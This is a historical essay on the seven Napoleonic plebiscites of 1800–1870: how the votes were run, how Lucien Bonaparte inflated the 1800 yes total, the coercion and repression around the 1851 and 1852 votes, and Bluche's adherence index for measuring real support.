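# The Napoleonic plebiscites and popular approval of one-man rule

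## What were the Napoleonic plebiscites?

The Napoleonic plebiscites were seven nationwide votes, between 1800 and 1870, in which French men said yes or no to a constitution, a title or a reform that put a Bonaparte in power or kept him there. Napoleon Bonaparte, the general who seized power in 1799 and later became the emperor Napoleon I, called four of them, in 1800, 1802, 1804 and 1815. His nephew Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, later Napoleon III, called the other three, in 1851, 1852 and 1870. The government always wrote the text. According to the official results, voters approved it every time, and the lowest share of yes votes was about 83 per cent, in 1870.

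### Votes without a ruler: 1793 and 1795

France voted on a constitution before either Bonaparte took power. After the Revolution abolished the monarchy in 1792, the National Convention, the elected assembly that governed France, held that a republican constitution needed the people's acceptance. In the summer of 1793 it sent its draft to the primary assemblies, the local meetings where citizens voted. Citizens could debate the draft at these meetings, and some assemblies accepted it only with conditions. The best modern reconstruction gives about 1.71 million unconditional yes votes, 140,000 yes votes with conditions and fewer than 13,000 no votes.

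The 1793 vote on the constitution was not fully free. The Montagnards, the radical faction that controlled the Convention, sent local officials to the revolutionary courts for criticising the constitution. They still cared about the count, and kept adding late returns until April 1794, six months after they had suspended the constitution, which never came into force.

In 1795, with the Montagnards out of power, the Convention put a new constitution to the primary assemblies. Roughly a million men voted yes and some 50,000 no. A companion decree, which reserved two thirds of the seats in the new legislature for members of the Convention, passed by only about 200,000 votes to 100,000. Parts of Paris took up arms over the decree, and a young general named Bonaparte made his reputation by commanding the guns that put down the rising. According to the historian Malcolm Crook in *Biting on the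 ballot*, these two votes were the only ones of the Revolution for which anyone tried to collect returns across the whole country.

The constitutions put to a vote in 1793 and 1795 did not name a ruler. Men who voted yes accepted a set of offices that later elections would fill.

### Brumaire and the first Napoleonic vote

The constitution of 1795 created the Directory, a regime with two legislative chambers and an executive of five directors. Its dreadful reputation is partly due to Bonaparte, who overthrew it. *Le Consulat de Bonaparte*, a history of the years 1799 to 1804, traces the picture of a rotting regime in need of a saviour to the propaganda he launched as soon as he had power. Still, the regime had real weaknesses. The directors had no right to dissolve the chambers, so when elections went against them they used force or cancelled the results. In 1798, before anyone had voted,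 they promised to annul unfavourable returns, according to Crook in *The Resistible Rise of Napoleon Bonaparte*. In 1799 French armies lost Italy and Switzerland. But by that autumn brigandage was in retreat in three quarters of the departments (the main administrative districts), as Jourdan notes in *Le Dix-huit Brumaire de Napoléon Bonaparte*, a critical review of Patrice Gueniffey's book on the coup. The Directory seems to have been exhausted, but the evidence does not show that it was doomed.

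One of the directors, Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, wanted a stronger constitution and needed a general to impose it. Bonaparte, who had deserted his command in Egypt, landed at Fréjus on 9 October 1799 and crossed France to cheering crowds. On 9 November 1799, 18 Brumaire of the Year VIII in the revolutionary calendar, the plotters had the legislature moved to Saint-Cloud, outside Paris, and the next day soldiers cleared the deputies from their hall. Sieyès had meant to rebalance the Republic's institutions, but Bonaparte rejected his draft constitution and took first place for himself. For this reason Jourdan, like Gueniffey, speaks of a second coup inside the first. The new regime, the Consulate, had three consuls, but the First Consul held nearly all the power.

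The constitution of December 1799 then went to a popular vote, as its two predecessors had, but this one named the men who would govern. Article 39 entrusted the government to three consuls and made Citizen Bonaparte the first of them for ten years, so voters could not accept the institutions without accepting him. Voters also no longer met in primary assemblies. Town halls, courts and notaries opened registers, one for yes and one for no, and each voter signed individually, without debating the text or being able to attach conditions.

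The order of events also changed. The government put the constitution into force in the last week of December 1799, when voting in the provinces had hardly begun, and did not announce the result until 7 February 1800. A vote that approves a change of power already in effect is an after-the-fact ratification. The votes of 1804, 1815 and 1851 followed the same pattern.

How much the yes vote of 1800 added to Bonaparte's claim to rule depends partly on how one sees the coup. Gueniffey calls the coup little more than an early election, because he thinks Bonaparte was already the popular choice. Jourdan agrees that many people were talking about Bonaparte, but doubts that most French people wanted to hand the state to so young a soldier, and thinks he proved himself as a statesman only afterwards. *Référendum national*, a dictionary entry that compares French and Swiss practice, dates the "plebiscitary"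 use of the popular vote from the First Empire, which began in 1804, but Article 39 is a good reason to date it from 1800.

### Consul for life, emperor, exile

In March 1802 Bonaparte made peace with Britain, and his supporters looked for a way to reward him. On 8 May a senator proposed making him consul for life. The Senate preferred a ten-year extension, which it passed by 61 votes to 2, according to Napoleon & Empire's *Chronology 1802*. Bonaparte answered that the people should confirm the decision. But the order for the vote, dated 10 May, asked whether he should be consul for life, which the Senate had declined to offer, according to Napoleon & Empire's *Napoleon's biography*. On 2 August the Senate had to proclaim that the people had approved, and two days later it amended the constitution to match.

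Both Napoleons changed the constitution by senatus-consulte, an act of the appointed Senate. The senatus-consulte of 18 May 1804 created the Empire by declaring that the government of the Republic "is entrusted to an Emperor", a phrase that *Le Consulat de Bonaparte* quotes for its oddity. Voters had no say on creating the Empire and could only approve or reject the rule that the title should pass down the Bonaparte family. Napoleon had already been emperor for months when the Senate announced their answer in November, and he was crowned on 2 December.

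Napoleon ruled as emperor for ten years, until a European coalition invaded France and forced him to abdicate in April 1814. Louis XVIII, brother of the king executed during the Revolution, took the throne. In March 1815 Napoleon escaped from the island of Elba and marched back to Paris, where he governed for about a hundred days. To win over liberals he offered an Additional Act to the constitutions of the Empire, which gave elected chambers a larger role, and held another plebiscite to approve it, but turnout was poor. He lost the battle of Waterloo on 18 June and abdicated again four days later.

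### The nephew

More than thirty years went by without a plebiscite. In February 1848 a revolution overthrew the last French king, and the Second Republic gave the vote to all adult men. Anceau (2009), in *Le coup d'État du 2 décembre 1851*, explains that its constitution gave the assembly and the president little power over each other. The president could not dissolve the Assembly, which could remove him only for high treason. Voters would elect him directly for four years, and he could not stand for immediate re-election. In December 1848 they chose Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, who had already attempted two coups and failed, by about 5.4 million votes.

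Louis-Napoleon wanted a second term and first tried to get it legally. Nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions to revise the constitution, and in July 1851 the Assembly voted for revision by 446 to 278, 97 votes short of the required three quarters. According to Anceau, he began to consider a coup only after this vote. The plotters chose 20 November, then 25 November, and finally 2 December, the anniversary of his uncle's coronation and of the victory at Austerlitz.

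Before dawn that day, troops occupied Paris and police arrested 78 people, including several leading deputies. Posters announced that the president had dissolved the Assembly, that all men could vote again, and that he was making a "loyal appeal to the whole nation". A law of May 1850 had removed about three in ten voters from the rolls. The army put down resistance in Paris and the provinces with bloodshed and mass arrests. On 20 and 21 December, with a third of the country under martial law, voters agreed to keep him in power and to let him write a constitution. "More than seven million votes have just absolved me," he said when he received the result. Anceau takes this as an implicit admission of guilt, and the word "absolved" strongly supports that reading.

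A year later Louis-Napoleon followed his uncle in becoming emperor. A senatus-consulte of 7 November 1852 restored the Empire, and voters approved it on 21 and 22 November. The official proclamation came on 2 December, and Fondation Napoléon's *Les "2-Décembre" napoléoniens* (2019) lists the other Napoleonic events that share that date. Napoleon III governed for almost eighteen years and relaxed his control through reforms in the 1860s, which voters approved by a wide margin in May 1870. He went to war with Prussia that July and surrendered at Sedan with his army in September. Two days later republicans in Paris proclaimed the Third Republic.

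### What the words mean

*Référendum national* defines a referendum as a mechanism by which citizens adopt or repeal a legal act. As the word applies to the Bonapartes, a plebiscite is a yes-or-no popular vote on a text that those in power put forward, and it approves a ruler or the ruler's powers. The two procedures are nearly the same, but a plebiscite's question is tied to a particular person, and the word now carries disapproval.

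That disapproval arose after the practice began. The Roman *plebiscitum* was a decision of the plebs, the common citizens. In 1851 and 1852 French officials used *plébiscite* for the text that the people adopted, which opened with "The people want", so citizens voted on a "draft plebiscite". By the end of the Second Empire the word had come to mean the vote itself, and people associated it with the arrests and silenced newspapers of December 1851. Victor Hugo, writing in exile, accused Louis-Napoleon of stealing every citizen's vote. A century later Charles de Gaulle called several referendums as president, and his opponents could condemn them just by calling them plebiscites. The association with 1851 may also have harmed the reputation of Brumaire. Gueniffey argues that contemporaries did not accuse Bonaparte of a coup d'état, and that the events of 1799 came to be called and understood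 as one only after the much bloodier coup of 1851.

Bonapartists called the practice the appeal to the people, meaning a ruler's right to put a question directly to all voters, bypassing elected assemblies. The constitution of January 1852 made it a standing right of the head of state. Bonapartism, the political tradition built on this right, combines a strong personal executive with a claim of direct popular approval. Caesarism is the broader term for rule by one man who claims the people's vote as his right to govern, and France under the Bonapartes is its best-known modern case. Louis-Napoleon himself drew the comparison with Rome, as his critics did. He admired Julius Caesar and code-named his plan for the coup "Rubicon", after the river that Caesar crossed to march on Rome.

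### Who voted, and the official results

Only men voted. The *Constitution du 22 Frimaire An VIII* gave citizenship to men of 21 and over who were born and resident in France, had registered in their district and had then lived in the country for a year. It suspended the rights of domestic servants. About seven million men were eligible to vote in 1802. From 1851, voters had to be at least 21 and to have lived in their commune for six months, and the rolls held nearly ten million names. Algeria's Muslim population, under French rule since the 1830s, had no vote.

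Women could not vote in any of the seven plebiscites, or in the referendums of 1793 and 1795. The *Constitution 5 fructidor an III* (1795) allowed a foreign man who had lived in France for seven years and paid direct tax to become a citizen by marrying a French woman, although she had no vote herself. French women first voted in 1945.

| Vote | The question in plain English | Official yes | Official no | How men voted |
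|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 (result 7 February) | Do you accept the new constitution, with Bonaparte as First Consul? | 3,011,007 | 1,562 | Signature in open registers |
| 1802 (result 2 August) | Should Napoleon Bonaparte be consul for life? | 3,568,885 | 8,374 | Signature in open registers |
| 1804 (result 6 November) | Should the title of emperor be hereditary in the Bonaparte family? | 3,572,329 | 2,569 | Signature in open registers |
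| 1815 (April and May) | Do you accept the Additional Act to the constitutions of the Empire? | 1,305,206 | 4,206 | Signature in open registers |
| 1851 (20–21 December) | Should Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte stay in power and draw up a constitution on the lines he has announced? | 7,439,216 | 640,737 | Secret paper ballot for civilians, open registers for the army and navy |
| 1852 (21–22 November) | Should the Empire return, with Louis-Napoleon as hereditary emperor? | 7,824,189 | 253,145 | Paper ballot, with soldiers voting separately |
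| 1870 (8 May) | Do you approve the liberal reforms made since 1860 and the new constitutional act? | 7,350,142 | 1,538,825 | Paper ballot |

Other sources give different totals. For 1802 the table follows the Senate's proclamation that August, while modern reference works usually print 3,653,600 yes votes, probably because more returns came in later. For 1804 some works give 3,521,675. The 1815 figure is incomplete, and historians who rechecked the registers have found more than 1.5 million yes votes. For 1851 Anceau takes 7,439,216 from the 1 January 1852 issue of the *Moniteur universel*, the government's newspaper. Two weeks later the newspaper printed 7,481,231, after late returns that included those from the Basses-Alpes, a department that had been in revolt and voted after the rest of the country.

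None of these discrepancies would change a result. In 1800, however, the interior minister, Bonaparte's brother Lucien, roughly doubled the number of yes votes in the total he announced.

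## How many people really voted yes between 1800 and 1815?

In February 1800 Lucien Bonaparte announced 3,011,007 yes votes for the new constitution, but only about 1.55 million men had voted for it. Historians have found no fraud on that scale in the three later votes. Around 3.6 million men signed in favor of making Napoleon consul for life in 1802, and most of those signatures seem to be genuine. The yes vote stopped growing in 1804, and by 1815 it had dropped back to about 1.5 million. The no vote stayed below 9,000 in every vote, in an electorate of about seven million, but it is a poor guide to how many people were opposed.

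### Signing the register

In all four votes men signed open registers, one for yes and one for no. Town halls, courts, notaries and justices of the peace (local magistrates who dealt with minor disputes) kept the registers open for days. A voter went to whichever office suited him and wrote his name, address and occupation. This took much less time than the primary assemblies of 1793, where he might spend a day on speeches and procedure. But nobody could easily check the result. A clerk could not easily tell whether a man had already signed elsewhere, and anyone who could not write needed somebody else to enter his name.

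Signing no was usually riskier than signing yes. Later voters, the mayor and the police could all read the names already on the page. According to Rabnett's essay *Support for Napoleon's Empire*, which draws on the historians Martyn Lyons and Karl Loewenstein, the authorities recorded who had voted no, then watched and harassed them. After Bonaparte narrowly survived a bomb in the rue Saint-Nicaise in Paris on 24 December 1800, people whom the government considered hostile could face indefinite detention or deportation to a colony. Men who thought of signing no in 1802 or 1804 therefore had more reason to be afraid than men who had done so in the first weeks of the Consulate.

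In most places, an opponent in 1802 would also have found the no register empty and had to be the first to sign it. About 60,000 registers reportedly reached Paris that year, containing a total of 8,374 no votes. Even if only half of the registers were for no votes, more than two thirds of that half must have been blank.

Some men signed no anyway. Lafayette, the general who had fought in the American War of Independence, voted against the life consulate in 1802, explaining that he could not support such an office until public liberty had proper guarantees. In 1793 a primary assembly could have recorded his answer as a yes with conditions, but the registers had columns only for yes and no, so he was counted as a no. Other men with the same reservations presumably signed yes or stayed at home.

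About 1,600 men voted no in 1800, 8,300 in 1802, 2,600 in 1804 and 5,700 in 1815. Even the 1802 figure, the highest, was roughly one eligible man in 840. French voters said no far more often under other procedures. Nearly 13,000 did so in 1793, during the Terror, when about half as many people voted as in 1802. Some 50,000 voted no in 1795, and more than 640,000 in December 1851, when civilians had paper ballots.

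Bonaparte in 1802 was surely more popular than the Convention had been in 1795, but popularity alone probably didn't cut the opposition to one or two voters in a thousand. The lack of secrecy can't be the whole explanation either, because the assemblies of 1793 often voted in the open too. Part of the difference may be that opponents in an assembly could hear each other argue and then vote together, while each man voted alone at a register.

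### How Lucien's ministry counted

Historians long used Lucien's total for 1800. In 1972 the French historian Claude Langlois published a long study, in three instalments, showing that it was false. He used the registers and local returns in the national archives to work out how many men had signed, and found that the figures the interior ministry had prepared for publication were far higher.

Some of the padding happened locally, before the returns reached Paris, but the ministry did most of it. Officials there raised the totals that came in from the provinces, sometimes by as many as 20,000 votes at a time. This added roughly 900,000 votes. The ministry also counted about half a million yes votes from the armed forces by recording the soldiers as having approved the constitution in a body, although nobody had held a real poll of the troops.

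In all, the ministry's total included about 1.46 million yes votes that nobody had cast, nearly half of what Lucien announced. About 6.5 million men were eligible to vote. The official figures put turnout at 46 per cent, which Lucien could present as close to half the nation, but Langlois's figures put it at 24 per cent.

The true figure may be lower still, because Langlois could only count the names he found, and a register that a mayor had filled in for his neighbours can look much like a genuine one. Some returns may also have gone missing, which would make his count too low. An estimate of about 1.5 million yes votes is probably as good as anyone will get.

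The ministry falsified the turnout, but this didn't change the outcome, since yes votes still outnumbered no votes by about a thousand to one. An honest count would have led to an awkward comparison with 1793, when about 1.85 million men had accepted the Montagnard constitution, some with conditions. Bonaparte had won more yes votes than the constitution of 1795, which received about a million, but fewer than the one drafted under the Terror.

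The Convention had collected returns for nine months. Lucien's ministry finished in little more than a month, and historians can confirm that it processed only about 12,000 registers. The fraud is good evidence that Bonaparte cared about the vote, even though the constitution was already in force by then. A government indifferent to the result would have had no reason to invent almost a million and a half votes. Bonaparte's government seems to have wanted an impressive number quickly, and to have had little interest in whether it was right. Langlois's title makes a similar charge by calling the vote "le coup d'État du 18 pluviôse an VIII", after the day Lucien announced the result (7 February 1800).

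### The rise of 1802 and the standstill of 1804

Lucien's fraud hid most of the rise in yes votes between 1800 and 1802. The 3,568,885 yes votes that the Senate proclaimed in August 1802 were less than a fifth more than the announced total for 1800, but 130 per cent more than the real total. About two million more men signed for Bonaparte in 1802 than in 1800, but his government could not boast about this increase without admitting the fraud.

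Most of the rise was probably real. The 1802 total kept growing after the Senate's proclamation, to about 3,650,000, as one would expect if clerks were still adding up registers as they arrived. The no vote also rose, from 1,562 in 1800 to 8,374 in 1802, and officials inventing most of the increase would have had little reason to invent more no votes. Bonaparte had also achieved more by the second vote. In 1800 he was a general who had just seized power in a country at war. By the summer of 1802 he had made peace with Austria and Britain and settled the quarrel with the Catholic Church.

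Within days of Lucien's announcement in 1800, a new law gave each department a prefect, an official whom the government appointed from Paris to run it. The vote of 1802 was the first in which prefects could press mayors to collect signatures. More efficient pressure, like greater popularity, would produce more genuine signatures. The returns offer no way to separate the two effects, so they don't show that two million men had become enthusiasts. About 52 per cent of eligible men signed yes in 1802, the highest share Bonaparte ever reached.

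In 1804 the question was whether the new imperial title should be hereditary, and the yes vote barely changed from 1802. The totals the Senate proclaimed for the two votes differ by fewer than 4,000. In modern reference works, the yes vote fell by about 130,000. The result was probably worse for Napoleon than either comparison suggests, because France had annexed Piedmont, in northern Italy, in September 1802, which enlarged the pool of voters. Historians also suspect that officials manipulated the 1804 total. They had time to do it, because the count ended on 2 August and the Senate announced the result only on 6 November.

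Local figures point the same way. *Voting in Toulouse, 1793–1815*, a page in the online French Revolution collection Liberty, Equality, Fraternity, summarises numbers that Lyons compiled. Napoleon had considerable support in Toulouse in 1802, but it declined afterwards, and by 1804 the Empire attracted no more yes votes there than the Jacobin Republic had in 1793. This fits what one would expect of a city with a strong Jacobin tradition, where men might accept a consul for life but balk at an emperor. That tradition also means Toulouse is not typical of France.

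Between 1802 and 1804 the no vote fell by more than two thirds, from 8,374 to 2,569. Opponents had more likely learned to keep their names out of the register than changed their minds, since in those same two years Napoleon stopped gaining supporters and gave up the last pretence of a republic.

### The vote of the Hundred Days

The 1815 vote is a useful check on the earlier ones because Napoleon's government was at its weakest. He had been back in power for a few weeks, the other European powers had declared him an outlaw, and a royalist rising broke out in the west in May. Voters were asked to approve the Additional Act, his concession to the liberals, but they were also voting on whether they wanted him back.

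The main study, Frédéric Bluche's *Le plébiscite des Cent-Jours* (1974), puts the yes vote at about 1.5 million and the no vote at about 5,700. This time the official total was too low, because the government published it before the count was complete and so left out some 200,000 votes for Napoleon.

About 1.5 million men voted yes in 1815, or 20 per cent of the roughly 7.5 million eligible. The total was almost the same in 1800, but the electorate was smaller then, so the share was 24 per cent.

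| Vote | Yes votes announced | Yes votes, best estimate | No votes | Yes votes as a share of eligible men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 3,011,007 | about 1.55 million | 1,562 | about 24% |
| 1802 | 3,568,885 | about 3.65 million | 8,374 | about 52% |
| 1804 | 3,572,329 | about 3.5 million, perhaps fewer | 2,569 | about half |
| 1815 | 1,305,206 | about 1.5 million | about 5,700 | about 20% |

Langlois's correction makes this series much easier to understand. On the official figures, Napoleon began with three million yes votes, kept that level for years and then lost more than half. On the corrected figures, he began with about 1.5 million, more than doubled that when he brought peace, and fell back to about 1.5 million after his defeat. Both low votes, in 1800 and 1815, came when a cautious man could doubt that the regime would last the year.

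That doubt also applies to the 1815 total. Signing yes is safe when the ruler is secure, but in the spring of 1815 it put a man's name, address and occupation on a list that the king's officials might soon read. After Waterloo, royalists in the south did hunt down and kill known Bonapartists. Open registers may therefore have frightened off some of Napoleon's supporters in 1815, just as they had always frightened off his opponents. So 1.5 million could be an underestimate of how many men wanted him back, though nobody can say by how much.

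France was also smaller in 1815, which complicates comparison with the earlier votes. Belgium, the Rhineland and Piedmont voted in 1804 but were no longer French in 1815, so their loss explains some of the fall of two million yes votes between the two plebiscites. This affects the comparison with 1800 less, because Piedmont and the other late annexations had not voted then either.

### What staying at home meant

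If few opponents dared to sign no, most of them must have signed nothing, but so did many men who were not opponents. Low turnout was normal in this period. Crook (2014) notes in *The First European Elections?* that in a dozen departments, turnout in the cantonal elections of 1797 to 1799, the first stage in choosing deputies and local officials, rarely averaged more than 20 per cent. The 24 per cent turnout of February 1800 looks close to ordinary by comparison, so it would be wrong to count the other 76 per cent as a silent vote against Bonaparte.

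The comparison isn't quite fair, because voting in a cantonal election took more effort. A voter had to attend an assembly and sit through several rounds of balloting, whereas signing a plebiscite register took a few minutes on any day he liked. If people had cared equally about both, more of them would presumably have voted in a plebiscite. By that standard, the turnout of 1800 was rather poor, though it shows a lack of interest at least as much as hostility.

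Changes in abstention are more informative than its level. By 1802 more than half of eligible men had managed to find a register and sign it, or get someone to sign for them, so illiteracy, distance and ignorance of the procedure cannot be the main reasons that large numbers of them did not vote in 1815. Between 1804 and 1815 the yes vote fell by about two million, while the no vote rose by only about 3,000. Even if lost territory accounts for a large part of that fall, the rest of the missing yes votes outnumber the new no votes by hundreds to one.

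Bluche mapped the areas where more than 80 per cent of voters stayed away, and Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *Abstention Rate in Napoleonic Plebiscites* reproduces the map. Enthusiasm for Napoleon's rule was greatest in the east, a border region crucial in his wars, and in the centre. It was weakest in the west, the old home of royalist revolt. This match with the regions' political history suggests that people abstained partly for political reasons, not only from laziness or bad roads.

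Low turnout in parts of the west partly reflects who controlled the countryside. Armed royalists were still active there in the winter of 1799–1800 and took up arms again in 1815, so in some villages it may have been impossible to keep a register open, or dangerous to be seen signing one. This hardly suggests that Napoleon had more consent than the turnout implies, since a government that could not safely open a register in a village can't have had much consent there.

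Abstaining was also the safest way to refuse. In a small commune the mayor could probably work out who had not signed yes, but a man who stayed at home could say he had been ill, away or busy in the fields. A man who had signed no had no such excuse. Abstention is therefore a better sign of dissent under the first Napoleon than the number of no votes, but it can't give an exact count. In 1804 a royalist in the Vendée and a Jacobin in Toulouse might both have stayed away, for opposite reasons, and the returns do not distinguish either of them from a farmer who had not bothered to vote.

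## Could people vote freely in 1851 and 1852?

People could not vote freely in either plebiscite, although civilians cast paper ballots, which made it much safer to vote no than it had been under the first Napoleon. In December 1851 a third of the country was under martial law, most opposition newspapers had disappeared, and many opponents were in prison or in hiding. By November 1852 the government had also shipped thousands of republicans to Algeria. Even so, most recent historians accept that a large majority backed Louis-Napoleon in 1851, though probably a smaller one than he announced. They have less confidence in the bigger yes vote of 1852.

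### The three weeks before the first vote

Louis-Napoleon had wanted the coup to be over before voters judged it, but it took longer than planned. On 2 December, as Anceau recounts, about 300 deputies, most of them conservatives, met in a Paris town hall and voted to remove him from office. Troops arrested some 220 of them. The next day republican deputies persuaded a few workers to build barricades. On 4 December the army stormed the barricades and opened fire on the boulevards, killing about a hundred demonstrators and passers-by. The French authorities counted fewer than 400 casualties in Paris, while the British ambassador put the number above 2,000.

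Revolts also broke out in the small towns and villages of 27 departments, mostly in the centre and south. Perhaps 100,000 men took part, led by lawyers, doctors and shopkeepers. They held Digne, the capital of the Basses-Alpes, for several days. The army caught the last bands the week the rest of France voted.

The government imposed a state of siege, under which the army took over policing and military courts could try civilians. It covered some departments that had stayed quiet, especially industrial ones that the government distrusted, and left out some where people had risen up.

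Davis (2002) writes in *Turning French Convicts into Colonists* that the authorities crammed more than 70,000 captured insurgents into prisons, forts and even a monastery. Anceau puts the number of people the government punished at just over 26,000, some of them in departments where almost nothing had happened. The government released many prisoners, so the two figures measure different things, but the gap is wide enough to make the 70,000 look doubtful.

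The arrests fell hardest on the people who could have organised a no vote. Agulhon (1974), in *La résistance au coup d'État en province*, notes that the authorities tracked down notables and educated activists but let many peasants escape. Gendarmes arrested Louis François Bouis, deputy mayor of the small town of Besse in the Var, on 16 December 1851, four days before the vote, according to *La Politique au village* (2003), a study of his case. In February a special tribunal sentenced him to ten years in Algeria.

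The government also allowed only friendly newspapers to appear, and prefects had secret funds to keep them in line. As Agulhon notes, only conservatives could publish in France, and they described the risings as a *jacquerie*, a peasant revolt of murder, rape and plunder. Morny, the president's half-brother and new interior minister, encouraged the exaggeration. In the 1860s the republican journalist Eugène Ténot questioned witnesses in the provinces and found that the rebels had rarely killed anyone and had hardly ever stolen. In 1868 the government secretly asked its prefects to prove him wrong, and they found nothing substantial. In December 1851, however, voters could not easily check these stories, and Louis-Napoleon was already presenting himself as the man who had saved society from the rebels.

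### From open registers to a paper ballot

The government originally planned to have voters sign registers, as Napoleon I had. A decree of 2 December required mayors to keep the registers open for eight days, and the army began signing at once. On 4 December a new decree gave civilians a secret vote instead, with a written or printed ballot.

The objections to the registers came from inside the regime, including from Maupas, the prefect of police, and Jérôme Bonaparte, the last surviving brother of Napoleon I. The critics feared that such clumsy, visible pressure would have a disastrous effect on public opinion, and Louis-Napoleon and Morny backed down. Worry about how the vote would look seems to explain the timing better than Anceau's view that the secret ballot was more a sign of confidence, allowed because the government felt strong enough. The change came on 4 December, the day the army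 stormed the barricades, when for a few hours Louis-Napoleon thought he might lose.

The historian Henri Guillemin suspected that the regime chose ballots because, unlike signed registers, they would leave no evidence if anyone altered the totals. Frédéric Bluche, who wrote the main study of the 1815 vote, thinks Guillemin was too fond of paradox. Guillemin was right about the evidence, though, because Claude Langlois could expose the fraud of 1800 by counting names, and nobody can do that with anonymous ballots that officials normally destroyed after the count.

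The armed forces still voted by signing registers. In the army 303,290 men signed yes and 37,359 signed no, so about 11 per cent voted no. In the navy 15,979 signed yes and 5,123 signed no, so about 24 per cent voted no. Both shares were higher than the 8 per cent in the whole country, which is surprising because soldiers and sailors had to sign their answers. Louis-Napoleon had the registers burned, saying he did not want to know who had opposed him, but the men could not have counted on that when they signed.

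Open voting had reduced opposition to almost nothing under the first Napoleon, but it clearly did not always have that effect. Soldiers and sailors may have been more hostile to the coup than civilians. It may also have mattered that a soldier could sign an existing no register, while a civilian who wanted to vote no usually had to find or write his own ballot.

### How secret was the secret ballot?

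Voters in 1851 had no polling booths or envelopes, which were introduced only by a law of 1913. *Ballot papers and the practice of elections* (Crook and Crook, 2015) explains that after 1848 Frenchmen prepared their ballots before they reached the polling station, or took a printed one from somebody handing them out. The voter then gave his folded paper to an official, who put it in the box. France had banned coloured ballots in 1848, but paper still varied in shade and thickness. *L'isoloir universel* (Crook and Crook, 2011) concludes that officials could quite easily recognise where a ballot had come from as the voter held it out.

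An incident from 1848 illustrates how little privacy a voter might have. In the village of Vabres, in the south-west, a tax official asked a voter named Barthès to show him his ballot. Barthès did, and let him change one of the names. The parish priest then came back, tore up the ballot and gave Barthès another. Rival camps were competing for votes in that election, whereas in 1851 one side had the prefects, the mayors and the army, and the other side's organisers were in hiding.

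The authorities handed out printed "yes" ballots, and officials often visited people at home in the days before the vote. Ballots marked "no" were scarce. A man could legally write his own, but if he could not write, he had to find someone he trusted to do it for him. Many mayors and civil servants were not keen Bonapartists, so the pressure must have varied a good deal from one commune to the next.

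The count was also biased. The prefect of the Seine, the department that included Paris, told polling officials to accept a ballot bearing only the words "Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte" as a yes. Some officials threw out irregular no ballots but counted equally irregular yes ballots. Discarding ballots cannot have hidden many no votes, because the official return for 1851 lists only about 37,000 spoiled ballots out of more than eight million.

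Abstaining was more conspicuous than it had been under the first Napoleon. Officials called out voters' names on the first day and called the absentees again on the second. The government feared abstention more than "no" votes, and left-wing republicans had urged their supporters to abstain, so a man who stayed away could easily be taken for one of them.

Some voters used their ballots to protest. *Subversive voting, or how the French spoil their ballot papers* (Oxford University Press, 2015) includes one from Dijon in 1851 with a picture celebrating the Republic of 1848. Other men wrote hostile comments, handed in blank paper or defaced the ballot an official had given them, which let them resist while appearing to use it. In 1852 a royalist near Marseille wrote, with many spelling mistakes, that he wanted no emperor and wished long life to "Henri V", the Bourbon claimant. Huet's *Le bulletin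 nul* (2010) treats the spoiled ballots of Paris in these years as a form of political resistance. These ballots are good evidence that a determined man could express opposition, but there are too few of them to show how many others were afraid to.

### The repression between the two votes

Most of the sentencing took place between the votes of December 1851 and November 1852. On 9 January 1852 the government banished 84 deputies, 18 of them temporarily, and condemned five more to deportation. From early February each department had a mixed commission, a special tribunal of the prefect, a general and a magistrate. The commissions met in private and heard neither the accused nor any witnesses. They could order police surveillance, exile or transportation to a penal colony.

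Louis-Napoleon publicly threatened transportation six days after the coup, so voters knew about the threat in December 1851. According to Davis, the commissions sentenced nearly 8,000 people to Algeria, and after pardons and reduced sentences the government sent just over 6,000. The first several hundred landed in Algiers on 27 February 1852. Others went to Guiana, in South America, where most of them died.

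In the Hérault, a southern department where there had been serious risings, the commission judged nearly 2,600 people and sentenced 1,574 of them to Algeria. Men like these could not vote in November, and their neighbours had seen what happened to them.

Louis-Napoleon also pardoned many people. He set up a commission to examine appeals and sent three envoys round the country to soften sentences. Davis suggests that he used clemency to build his popularity. The prospect of clemency may also have encouraged yes votes, because a family hoping to bring a father home from Algeria had good reason to avoid any sign of hostility.

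### Bluche's adherence index

Bluche wanted a measure of support that made some allowance for these conditions, because the usual percentages were not much help. The no vote was under 8 per cent of valid votes in 1851 and barely above 3 per cent in 1852, so the yes share of votes cast looks enormous everywhere. It also leaves out opponents who stayed at home. The yes share of registered voters accounts for them, but it does not distinguish a man who voted no from one who was too ill to vote.

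Bluche thought that voting no without a booth took more determination than abstaining, and gave it more weight. His adherence index is worked out as follows:

1. Subtract the no votes from the yes votes.
2. Divide the result by the number of registered voters.
3. Multiply by 100.

Suppose two towns each have 100 registered voters and 60 yes votes. In one, 10 men vote no and 30 stay away, so the index is 50. In the other, nobody votes no and 40 stay away, so the index is 60. Bluche counts spoiled ballots as abstentions and accepts the small distortion this causes. For the whole country in 1851, the index was about 68, with nearly ten million registered voters.

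For each place, Bluche then calculates the index for both 1851 and 1852 and keeps the lower one. He reasons that officials pushed the vote up by different amounts in different years. In 1852 they seem to have concentrated on the towns, where the vote had gone badly for the government the year before, and to have relaxed a little in the countryside. The question had also become clearer, since voters now knew they were approving an empire. Where support fell, the lower figure is probably closer to what people wanted, while a jump in support is suspicious. The method would be unfair to Louis-Napoleon where voters were both freer and more favourable in the year with the higher index, but Bluche expects such cases to be rare. He still thinks the lower index is too high, and much too high in some regions.

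In Toulouse, for example, 11,045 of the 28,411 registered voters voted yes in 1851 and 6,000 voted no. The difference of 5,045 votes gives an index of 17.8. In 1852, 13,952 of the 24,602 registered voters voted yes and 1,241 voted no, a difference of 12,711 votes and an index of 51.7. Bluche's method uses the 1851 index.

Part of the rise came from the removal of 3,809 names from the roll. If the roll had stayed at 28,411, the votes of 1852 would have given an index of 44.7, so the shorter roll accounts for about 7 of the 34 points gained. This assumes that the missing men would not have voted. If some of them had voted no in 1851, removing them also cut the no vote, and the shorter roll accounts for more of the rise. But even if all 3,809 had voted no, their removal would not explain the whole fall of 4,759 in the no vote, or any of the 2,907 extra yes votes.

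The same calculation works for other towns where Bluche noticed a sudden change.

| Town | Fall in registered voters | Index 1851 | Index 1852 | Index 1852 if the roll had not shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toulouse | 13.4% | 17.8 | 51.7 | 44.7 |
| Strasbourg | 18.5% | 16.6 | 49.7 | 40.5 |
| Dijon | 7.5% | 21.9 | 58.4 | 54.1 |
| Limoges | 6.6% | 24.2 | 58.2 | 54.3 |
| Chalon-sur-Saône | 13.0% | 12.9 | 51.6 | 44.9 |
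| Issoudun | 7.3% | 15.4 | 49.0 | 45.4 |

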